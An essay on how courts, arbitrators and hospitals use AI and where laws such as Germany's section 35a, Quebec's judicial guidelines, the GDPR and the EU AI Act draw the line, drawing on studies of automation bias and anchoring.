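Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 percent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20 percent right, and even the most experienced got only about 45 percent right.

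Further tests can show that a radiologist deferred to a bad suggestion, but there is no such test for a hard legal case, so a judge who deferred too easily might never find out. Workload also affects how people respond to automated advice, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, and courts mostly turn to AI because they have too many cases.

Anchoring is the pull of a number or answer that a person has already seen. Unlike automation bias, it does not require trust in the source. In a German experiment published in 2006, legal professionals rolled loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled a total of 3 gave about five months on average, and those who rolled 9 gave about eight. Spamann's experiment with judges from seven countries barely detected an effect of precedent. It also included an arbitrary number, and Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman point out in *Law is vulnerable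 to AI influence; interface design can help* that this number affected sentences at least as much as precedent did.

Telling judges they are free to reject a model's advice is a weak safeguard, because a judge who rejects a proposed six-year sentence may still choose one closer to six years than she would have chosen without the advice.

Loss of skill takes longer to appear. A 2025 study of Polish endoscopy centres compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after the centres began using it for other patients. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the change and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the drop.

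The evidence on judges comes mostly from their own accounts of their work. *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, by Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, reports on focus groups held in 2025 with 12 British judges, five of them from the UK Supreme Court. Most of the Supreme Court judges said they write their own judgments. One uses an assistant's research but then reads the cases personally. Another participant said that writing the difficult part of a judgment requires the judge to "think through the result in a human way".

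If that is right, a judge who stops writing may lose a check on the decision as well as a skill, because people sometimes discover that a conclusion is wrong when they cannot write a convincing argument for it. Nielsen and colleagues cite a study of judges in Shenzhen, China, who first chose the winning side and then asked a language model to justify the decision. The model always supported their decision, which made errors in its reasoning easy to overlook.

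The British judges' views on where AI could help varied with their court. One thought AI could usefully set out the facts in an appeal, where an earlier court has already established them. A judge who hears trials placed finding the facts "very much on the human side of the boundary", since it may require deciding who is telling the truth.

### Judge Newsom and the trampoline

The best-known example of a judge consulting a language model is a concurring opinion by Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024). The insurance dispute raised the question of whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". Newsom thought about this for "hours and hours (and hours)", found the dictionaries unhelpful and asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard. ChatGPT's answer supported calling it landscaping, while Bard's was less definite. Newsom published the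 answers in an appendix, but they did not decide the appeal.

In March 2025, Nielsen and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 the trampoline question ten times each. GPT-4 answered yes eight times and leaned towards yes twice, while Gemini 1.5 leaned towards no all ten times. Google had replaced Bard with Gemini three months before the court's decision. The researchers could make this check because Newsom had been open, but a reader of the opinion alone could not have known how much the answer depended on the model.

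Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, the court had to decide whether a robber had "physically restrained" a cashier by pointing a gun at the cashier for less than a minute. Newsom asked three models, ten times each, what the phrase meant. They consistently said it required tangible force, and Newsom thought this shared element made the definition more likely to be correct. Thirty answers are better evidence than one, but the models may share a mistake. Even if they describe ordinary usage correctly, that might not settle whether a sentencing rule should cover a threat at gunpoint.

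Nielsen and colleagues suggest that judges will turn to AI mostly in hard cases, where uncertainty makes people look for help but models may be less reliable. Newsom's trampoline query and the close call in Dane County fit this pattern, but nobody seems to have tested the idea systematically. If it is correct, judges will not follow the usual advice to start with routine cases.

*An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) cites a survey of 112 federal judges. Over 60 percent had tried AI for their work, but only 22 percent used it at least weekly.

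### Forms of advice that leave more to the judge

When a model gives a verdict, the person deciding can only accept or reject it. A model can also help in other ways, but researchers know least about the kinds of advice that leave that person the most to do.

| Form of support | What the judge still has to do | Evidence of its effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Accept or reject it | Bail trial; experiments with radiologists and lay people |
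| Prediction | Weigh it against everything else | Bail trial; Green and Chen's experiment |
| Research memo | Apply the law and weigh the principles | Mostly demonstrations of what AI can find |
| Arguments for both sides | Weigh them and decide | Proposals and demonstrations |
| Critique of a draft | Decide first, then reconsider | Proposals |

A research memo can bias a decision by leaving something out, even though it seems the most modest kind of help. Ho and Martin asked an AI agent to analyse public objections to a change in environmental regulations. In 18 minutes it searched 88,800 comments and wrote a useful memo with references. They discovered only by inspecting its steps that it had retrieved just the top ten results for each search. A judge who read only the memo might have assumed that it covered every important objection.

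Better tools can reduce this problem. Ho and Martin describe a system built to search statutes, which they tested against a 43-page list that Justice Stephen Breyer had compiled for a 2010 dissent. In under an hour, the system found 93 percent of the offices on the list and at least eight plausible ones that Breyer had missed. This was a good test because people could check each statute.

An ordinary chat window shows one answer at a time, which hides how easily another model or wording could have produced a different one. Nielsen and colleagues therefore recommend a tool that sends several versions of a question to several models, repeats each many times, displays the answers together and saves a record. With this tool, a judge would have seen at once that the models disagreed about the trampoline.

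They repeated Newsom's queries and showed that this works, but did not test whether it changes judges' decisions. It could backfire when the answers agree, since people tend to treat consistency as a sign of correctness. Their suggestion to highlight the important passages in long documents while leaving the full text in place has more support. One such display helped people answer questions about general texts faster and more accurately.

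Judges could also ask a model for the best arguments on each side, as Brandon Waldon and colleagues have suggested. This might keep them from anchoring on a single verdict. Nielsen and colleagues worry that anchoring would remain a problem and that the arguments might change from one run to the next. Judges would also need to know whether one side's case looked weaker because it was weaker or because the model had argued it badly.

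Ho and Martin's experiment in preparing for oral argument shows what such help might look like. They used the briefs in *TikTok v. Garland*, a case about the American law against the app's Chinese ownership. When asked to distinguish an awkward precedent, the model immediately made points that the government's lawyer had made only after a judge pressed him. But when a question misstated what another case had decided, the model accepted the mistake and reasoned from it. A judge who misremembered a precedent might therefore get a persuasive argument based on her own error.

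They also had a model write questions for the judges to ask. Conference attendees shown one real and one generated question were divided over which was which. However, the model gave each issue about as much attention as the briefs did, whereas judges often use a hearing to explore what the lawyers have avoided, which may be the most important issue in a hard case.

An AI model would critique a judge's reasoning only after the judge has reached a view, so its opinion could not anchor the first draft. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that the public agree on a set of principles without knowing which cases they will affect. A model would use them to check whether a judge's reasoning plausibly extends the precedents. A second version would learn from past cases which outcomes usually follow from which facts, and report when a decision departs from the trend. Caputo hopes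 this would make it harder for judges to choose the result they want and justify it afterwards.

He has not tested the proposal, but it would probably work best on ordinary mistakes. In Klerman and Spamann's experiment, for example, 14 judges overlooked the friends' shared home state. A model that compared a draft with the file could point this out, and the judge could confirm it in a minute.

Hard cases are different because the precedents may support more than one result. Either decision might then pass a plausibility check, however the judge reached it. A check against past trends would favour the conventional answer. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, it might well have passed Gray's dissent, which would have let the murderer inherit, and flagged Earl's opinion, which is now the law. Caputo acknowledges that the obvious final step would be to let the model decide cases itself. A judge who expected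 the model to flag every departure from the trend might let it decide long before that. It would be safer to ask the model only what the draft has left out. Earl could then still explain why he was departing from the statute's words.

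## Where do laws, courts and hospitals draw the line?

A judge can weigh the principles personally and ask an AI system only what a draft judgment has left out. European Union officials would exempt a tool built for this from the EU's strictest requirements. The courts of Quebec advise judges against it because it means giving a draft judgment to the tool. Such disagreements arise partly because lawmakers and courts use different criteria. Some consider the official's discretion, and others consider the task, the influence of the output, the sector or the parties' consent. None of these is the same as a conflict of principles, although discretion comes close.

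### Decisions that leave the official no choice

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) lets an agency issue a decision entirely by machine if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). An official has discretion when the law leaves the response open, for example by providing that an agency "may" order the removal of an illegal building. An official has a margin of assessment when courts will not fully re-examine how the official applied a term, as with the grading of an essay in a state examination.

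*Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026) says the benefit of automation is that it frees civil servants for atypical cases and for tasks that require judgment and empathy. Section 35a fits that aim fairly well because it can allow an automated order to pay a fixed fee but usually rules out automating a decision that weighs a family's interests against the public's.

But a decision can be hard even when the law leaves no discretion. German trade law requires the authorities to ban a trader who is "unreliable". Once they find a trader unreliable, they have no discretion over the ban. They also have no margin of assessment in making that finding, because the courts review it in full, as if the word had one right answer. A legislature could therefore let a program impose such bans without breaching the limit in section 35a, even though it is often hard to say whether a ten-year-old fraud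 conviction makes someone unreliable today. The section also forbids some harmless automation. An agency that "may" waive a €10 late fee cannot leave the waiver to a computer, even if it has waived the fee for every first offender for years.

The line is easy to enforce before a system goes into use, because a lawyer can usually tell from the statute whether officials have a choice. It is much harder to enforce afterwards, because section 35a covers only complete automation. The section no longer applies if an official approves each output with a click, even without reading it. The ban on automating discretion also would not have stopped a scheme like Robodebt, where the government translated a fixed rule into a faulty calculation.

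Another provision of the same German Act partly addresses the problem of the missing letter from the court's clerk. It requires an agency that automates its decisions to consider relevant facts that the person supplies and the automated process would miss. German tax returns have a free-text field for this purpose, and an entry there is a ground for having an official handle the return. This lets people mark their own cases as unusual, which is probably more reliable than relying on a program to detect them.

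### Tasks a judge may hand over

In March 2026, a Montreal newspaper reported that a Quebec judge's decision cited cases that did not exist. According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026), this added urgency to work on rules for the province's judges. The chief judges published them on 31 August as the Quebec courts' *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*.

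Under the guidelines, AI must not be used ("elle ne doit pas être utilisée") to determine the legal outcome, assess credibility, interpret disputed facts, formulate the reasons for a decision or weigh the relevant factors ("la pondération des facteurs pertinents"). Judges may consider using AI to correct or translate texts they have written, other than draft judgments. They may also use it to put facts they have already identified in chronological order, to summarise testimony without interpreting it, and to find information in a particular document. They must check everything against the source.

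This reserves the weighing for judges more explicitly than the German rule does, but it also reserves many tasks that involve no weighing, such as drafting a standard order that dismisses a late appeal. A South African case shows the kind of AI use that a strict division by task can forbid. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) describes how a bank sought to repossess a Mercedes from a customer who said it had not credited his manual payments. The judge had ChatGPT reconcile the customer's records with the bank's ledger, checked the result and disclosed this in the judgment. The payments had all been credited, and the customer lost the car.

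In Quebec, that would probably count as interpreting disputed facts, and it did defeat the customer's main argument. It still seems one of the safer uses of AI in a court, because either side could check each payment against the ledger. Whether people can check the output seems to matter more here than how close the task comes to deciding the case.

South Africa's judiciary had not finished its AI policy by October 2026. In another case Mawson describes, Judge Ingrid Opperman distinguished "AI as an assistant" from AI as a decision-maker. A lawyer Mawson quotes thinks this allows AI even to write drafts, provided the judge checks them and remains responsible for them. That is reasonable for the late appeal, but in the chemotherapy case, a judge who only checked a fluent draft might never work out why the child's life should outweigh the objections.

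Quebec's guidelines allow "descriptive selection", which records what someone said and in what order, but reserve for the judge any selection of what is relevant or credible. That line is hard to maintain in a summary, which has to leave something out. If a model reduces two hours of the parents' evidence to one page and drops their account of the first course of chemotherapy, it has in effect selected what is relevant, although nobody asked it to. A judge who properly carries out the duty to check the summary against the recording would find the omission, but would save little time.

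### How much the decision depends on the output

Many courts use a simpler rule, that a person must decide. Quebec's labour tribunal, the Tribunal administratif du travail, calls decision-making "a human responsibility" in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Activities*. Council of Europe guidelines say that people must have access to a human judge and that the output of generative AI is never binding. In 2022, China's Supreme People's Court ruled out AI decisions in place of a judge's, however advanced the technology, and allowed judges to use AI output only for reference.

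A rule that AI output must not bind the judge is easy to satisfy on paper, but non-binding output can still anchor the judge's decision. A better rule would depend on how far the output determines the decision in practice, as European data protection law partly does.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

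The word "solely" seemed to leave a large gap, because one company could calculate a score and an employee of another could make the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case where a lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, gave them a poor score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an agency probably could not avoid Article 22 by having a clerk sign every proposed dismissal without reading it.

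The SCHUFA test identifies delegated decisions well, but it has little to do with how hard a case is. It would apply to the automatic dismissal of a late appeal, but not to a recommendation in the chemotherapy case that a judge considered for an afternoon and then followed, even if it changed how the judge weighed the child's suffering.

How strongly someone draws on a score is also hard to measure. In the bail trial in Dane County, the commissioner's decisions usually matched the recommendation, but they did so nearly as often when the score was withheld. Few agencies withhold their scores at random, so neither they nor the people affected can usually tell whether the score influenced a decision or only matched it. Enforcement is even weaker in court, because the GDPR bars data protection authorities from supervising judges acting in their judicial capacity.

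### Courts as a high-risk sector

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems largely by their area of use. Its high-risk category includes systems intended to assist a judge in "researching and interpreting facts and the law" or in applying the law to the facts, according to the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*. The Act permits these systems, but suppliers must manage the risks, keep records and design for human oversight, which includes making users aware of automation bias. *Recital 61* adds that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity", although a recital helps courts interpret a law and cannot create a prohibition by itself.

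Under amendments that the European Union made in 2026, these duties do not apply until 2 December 2027. A high-risk system already in use by then is covered only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A court that installed a drafting system today could therefore use it for more than three and a half years before the duties applied.

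In the Commission's examples, the sector matters more than the difficulty of the case. A system that drafts payment orders counts as high-risk even when nobody disputes the debt. The Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making" (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The Commission considers a draft decision too close to the outcome to qualify for this exemption.

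The examples come close to separating easy cases from hard ones in one respect. A system that sorts incoming claims by type is exempt, but if it also recommends whether a claim is admissible, it stays exempt only if it performs nothing beyond technical checks. Comparing a filing date with a deadline is presumably a technical check, but deciding whether a clerk's letter excuses a late filing presumably isn't.

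Quebec's courts and the Commission treat several uses differently. In this table, "exempt" means not subject to the high-risk duties, and "high-risk" means allowed with safeguards.

| Use of AI | Quebec courts | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the style of a draft judgment | Excluded | Exempt |
| Arranging events in order of time | Allowed for facts the judge has identified | Not high-risk |
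| Searching for legal sources | Only within a document given to the tool | Exempt for ordinary searches of case law |
| Suggesting how precedents apply to the facts | Excluded | High-risk |
| Drafting the reasons | Excluded | High-risk |
| Checking a finished draft for facts it overlooks | Excluded, because the tool must not receive drafts | Exempt if the tool suggests no answers |

Quebec's line seems most mistaken in the last row, since this kind of check comes after the judge has reached a view and is easy to verify. The courts exclude it to protect confidentiality, and note that judges have no approved, secure tool. They plan to revise the guidelines, and an approved tool could remove this objection.

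Because the EU classifies AI systems by sector, it can also treat cases that raise the same question differently. A system that helps a judge apply the law to the parents' refusal of chemotherapy is high-risk. The rules on the administration of justice do not cover a system that helps a hospital ethics committee discuss the same child, although the committee has to weigh the same considerations. *The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law* criticises the Act for not directly addressing government agencies' use of AI in discretionary decisions. Germany's rule, by contrast, depends on whether a decision is discretionary.

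Enforcement depends on a system's intended purpose. Few general chatbots have a stated purpose of helping judges apply the law. A court that officially adopted one for that purpose might have to take on the supplier's duties, but a judge who pastes a file into a chatbot at home would be very hard to detect.

### Parties who agree to an AI arbitrator

Private arbitration can give AI a larger role than most courts do because the parties consent to it. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers private dispute resolution, introduced an "AI Arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses. Both sides file their documents and correct the system's summaries of them. The system then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues. Both sides must agree to the process, according to the AAA's *AI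 Arbitrator*. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025) reports that the system was trained on about 1,400 earlier cases that arbitrators had decided on documents alone.

Under the American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the parties consent to have the AI make a "preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator then reviews, validates and finalises. The *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since February, keep that phrase, although the AAA insists that the human arbitrator always decides. The arbitrator therefore starts from the AI's analysis, the order most likely to produce anchoring. The parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award, so they cannot tell whether the arbitrator changed anything. The AAA could reduce this concern by publishing how often arbitrators depart from the draft.

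The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* answered "Not yet" to whether the system suits complex or subjective cases. Excluding live witnesses removes many disputes about credibility, but principles can still conflict. Suppose a contract requires a subcontractor to claim for extra work within ten days, and he claims on day thirteen after the site manager emailed him to take his time. The documents settle every fact, but somebody still has to decide whether the deadline or fairness should prevail, much as in the late appeal with the clerk's letter.

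Consent is a good reason to allow delegation when two companies are arguing about money, because each can give up its own claim to a fully human decision. It is a weaker reason if a small subcontractor accepted the process in a standard contract long before any dispute. It can't justify delegation in the chemotherapy case, because the person with most at stake is a nine-year-old, who is too young to consent.

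There is little evidence yet on how the system performs. The AAA advertises cases that finish 20 to 25 percent faster and cost at least 35 percent less. It now calls these figures early results, but it published nearly the same ones in October 2025, before the launch. The law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026) reported that the system had not produced an award by March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* gives another AAA estimate, that the time would fall from 60–75 days to 30–45, which would be a much larger saving. None of these figures measures whether the awards are right.

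### Rules that apply in hospitals

Hospitals face a mix of general rules. The first principle in the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI in health is that people should remain in control of medical decisions. This applies equally to calculating a dose and amputating a leg, so it does little to help an ethics committee decide which uses are riskier. The GDPR is stricter about fully automated decisions that rely on health data, which generally require either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. As with credit scores, this limit matters less once a doctor really considers the output.

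The AI Act's duties for high-risk medical devices start on 2 August 2028, later than those for courts. It is unclear whether the medical device duties would cover a program like METHAD, which advises on the ethics of a treatment but does not diagnose. That would probably depend on the purpose its maker claimed for it.

English law on patients who lack capacity draws a more useful line, although Parliament passed it in 2005 without AI in mind. The Mental Capacity Act places duties on "the person making the determination" of a patient's best interests, who must consider the patient's past and present wishes and, where practicable, consult those who care for her. If the woman with the infected foot lacked capacity, a doctor could use AI to search the nursing notes for what she had said. A doctor who relied on a model's guess about her wishes, without talking to her or her family, would probably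 breach the Act even if the guess was correct. The Act requires these steps whatever tools the doctor uses, and a court can check with the records and the family whether the doctor took them.

### Finding out who crossed the line

Judges already use these tools, so the rules need some means of enforcement. Most of the US federal judges in the survey Ho and Martin cite had tried AI for their work. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project Summary of Results* (2026) reports that several judges in Quebec were using it without supervision by 2024. In a trial that followed, described in the court's *AI Pilot Project Report* (2026), 22 volunteers, about one in nine of the court's judges, tried nine AI tools for work such as translation and legislative research.

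The Canadian Judicial Council (2024) warned that some judges may not know they are using AI, because suppliers increasingly build generative AI into ordinary software. AI can also enter judges' work through law clerks, who often do research or drafting for them. When Canadian Lawyer surveyed Canadian courts in 2026, eleven said the Council's guidelines shaped their judges' use of AI, but only three had rules for clerks.

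Quebec's guidelines are written as recommendations and include an optional checklist, so they depend mainly on judges policing themselves. eDiscovery Today's *Judicious Judge's Guide* (2026) reports that four judges and a law professor in the United States have written a guide that applies the existing code of judicial conduct to AI. Breaching a code of conduct can lead to discipline, but only if someone discovers the breach.

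So far, invented citations have been the usual sign that a decision-maker relied on AI. In a dispute involving Santé Québec, the public body that runs the province's health services, the arbitrator Michel Jeanniot issued an award whose legal argument rested entirely on sources that did not exist. Judge Martin Sheehan ruled that an arbitrator could not delegate the decision to anyone else, least of all a language model, according to The Tribune, a student newspaper. The court set the award aside. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could have detected such reliance if the citations had been real. As models invent fewer cases, this evidence will become rarer, though arbitrators may delegate just as much of the decision.

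Suing a judge for relying on AI is unlikely to succeed in the United States. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, decided in August 2026, a man claimed that a Nevada judge had let AI decide his entire case. He argued that the ruling was therefore not a judicial act and that the judge had lost the usual judicial immunity from claims for damages. Federal judge Gloria Navarro disagreed, as Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports. Deciding a pending case is a normal judicial function, and immunity covers even serious mistakes and malice. Navarro did not decide whether the Nevada judge had used AI or whether the law would have allowed it.

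This does not conflict with the Quebec ruling, because an immune judge's decision can still be overturned on appeal. But an appeal court sees the published reasons but not how the judge reached them, and a model can write respectable reasons for either side. Disclosure helps more, as it did for the customer with the Mercedes, who at least knew which calculation to check.

Quebec's optional checklist includes a step to safeguard judges' own thinking: working out and recording an analysis before consulting the AI tool. A dated record would be good evidence that the judge had weighed the case first. The losing party would probably never see it, though, because the same guidelines stress the secrecy of judges' deliberations.
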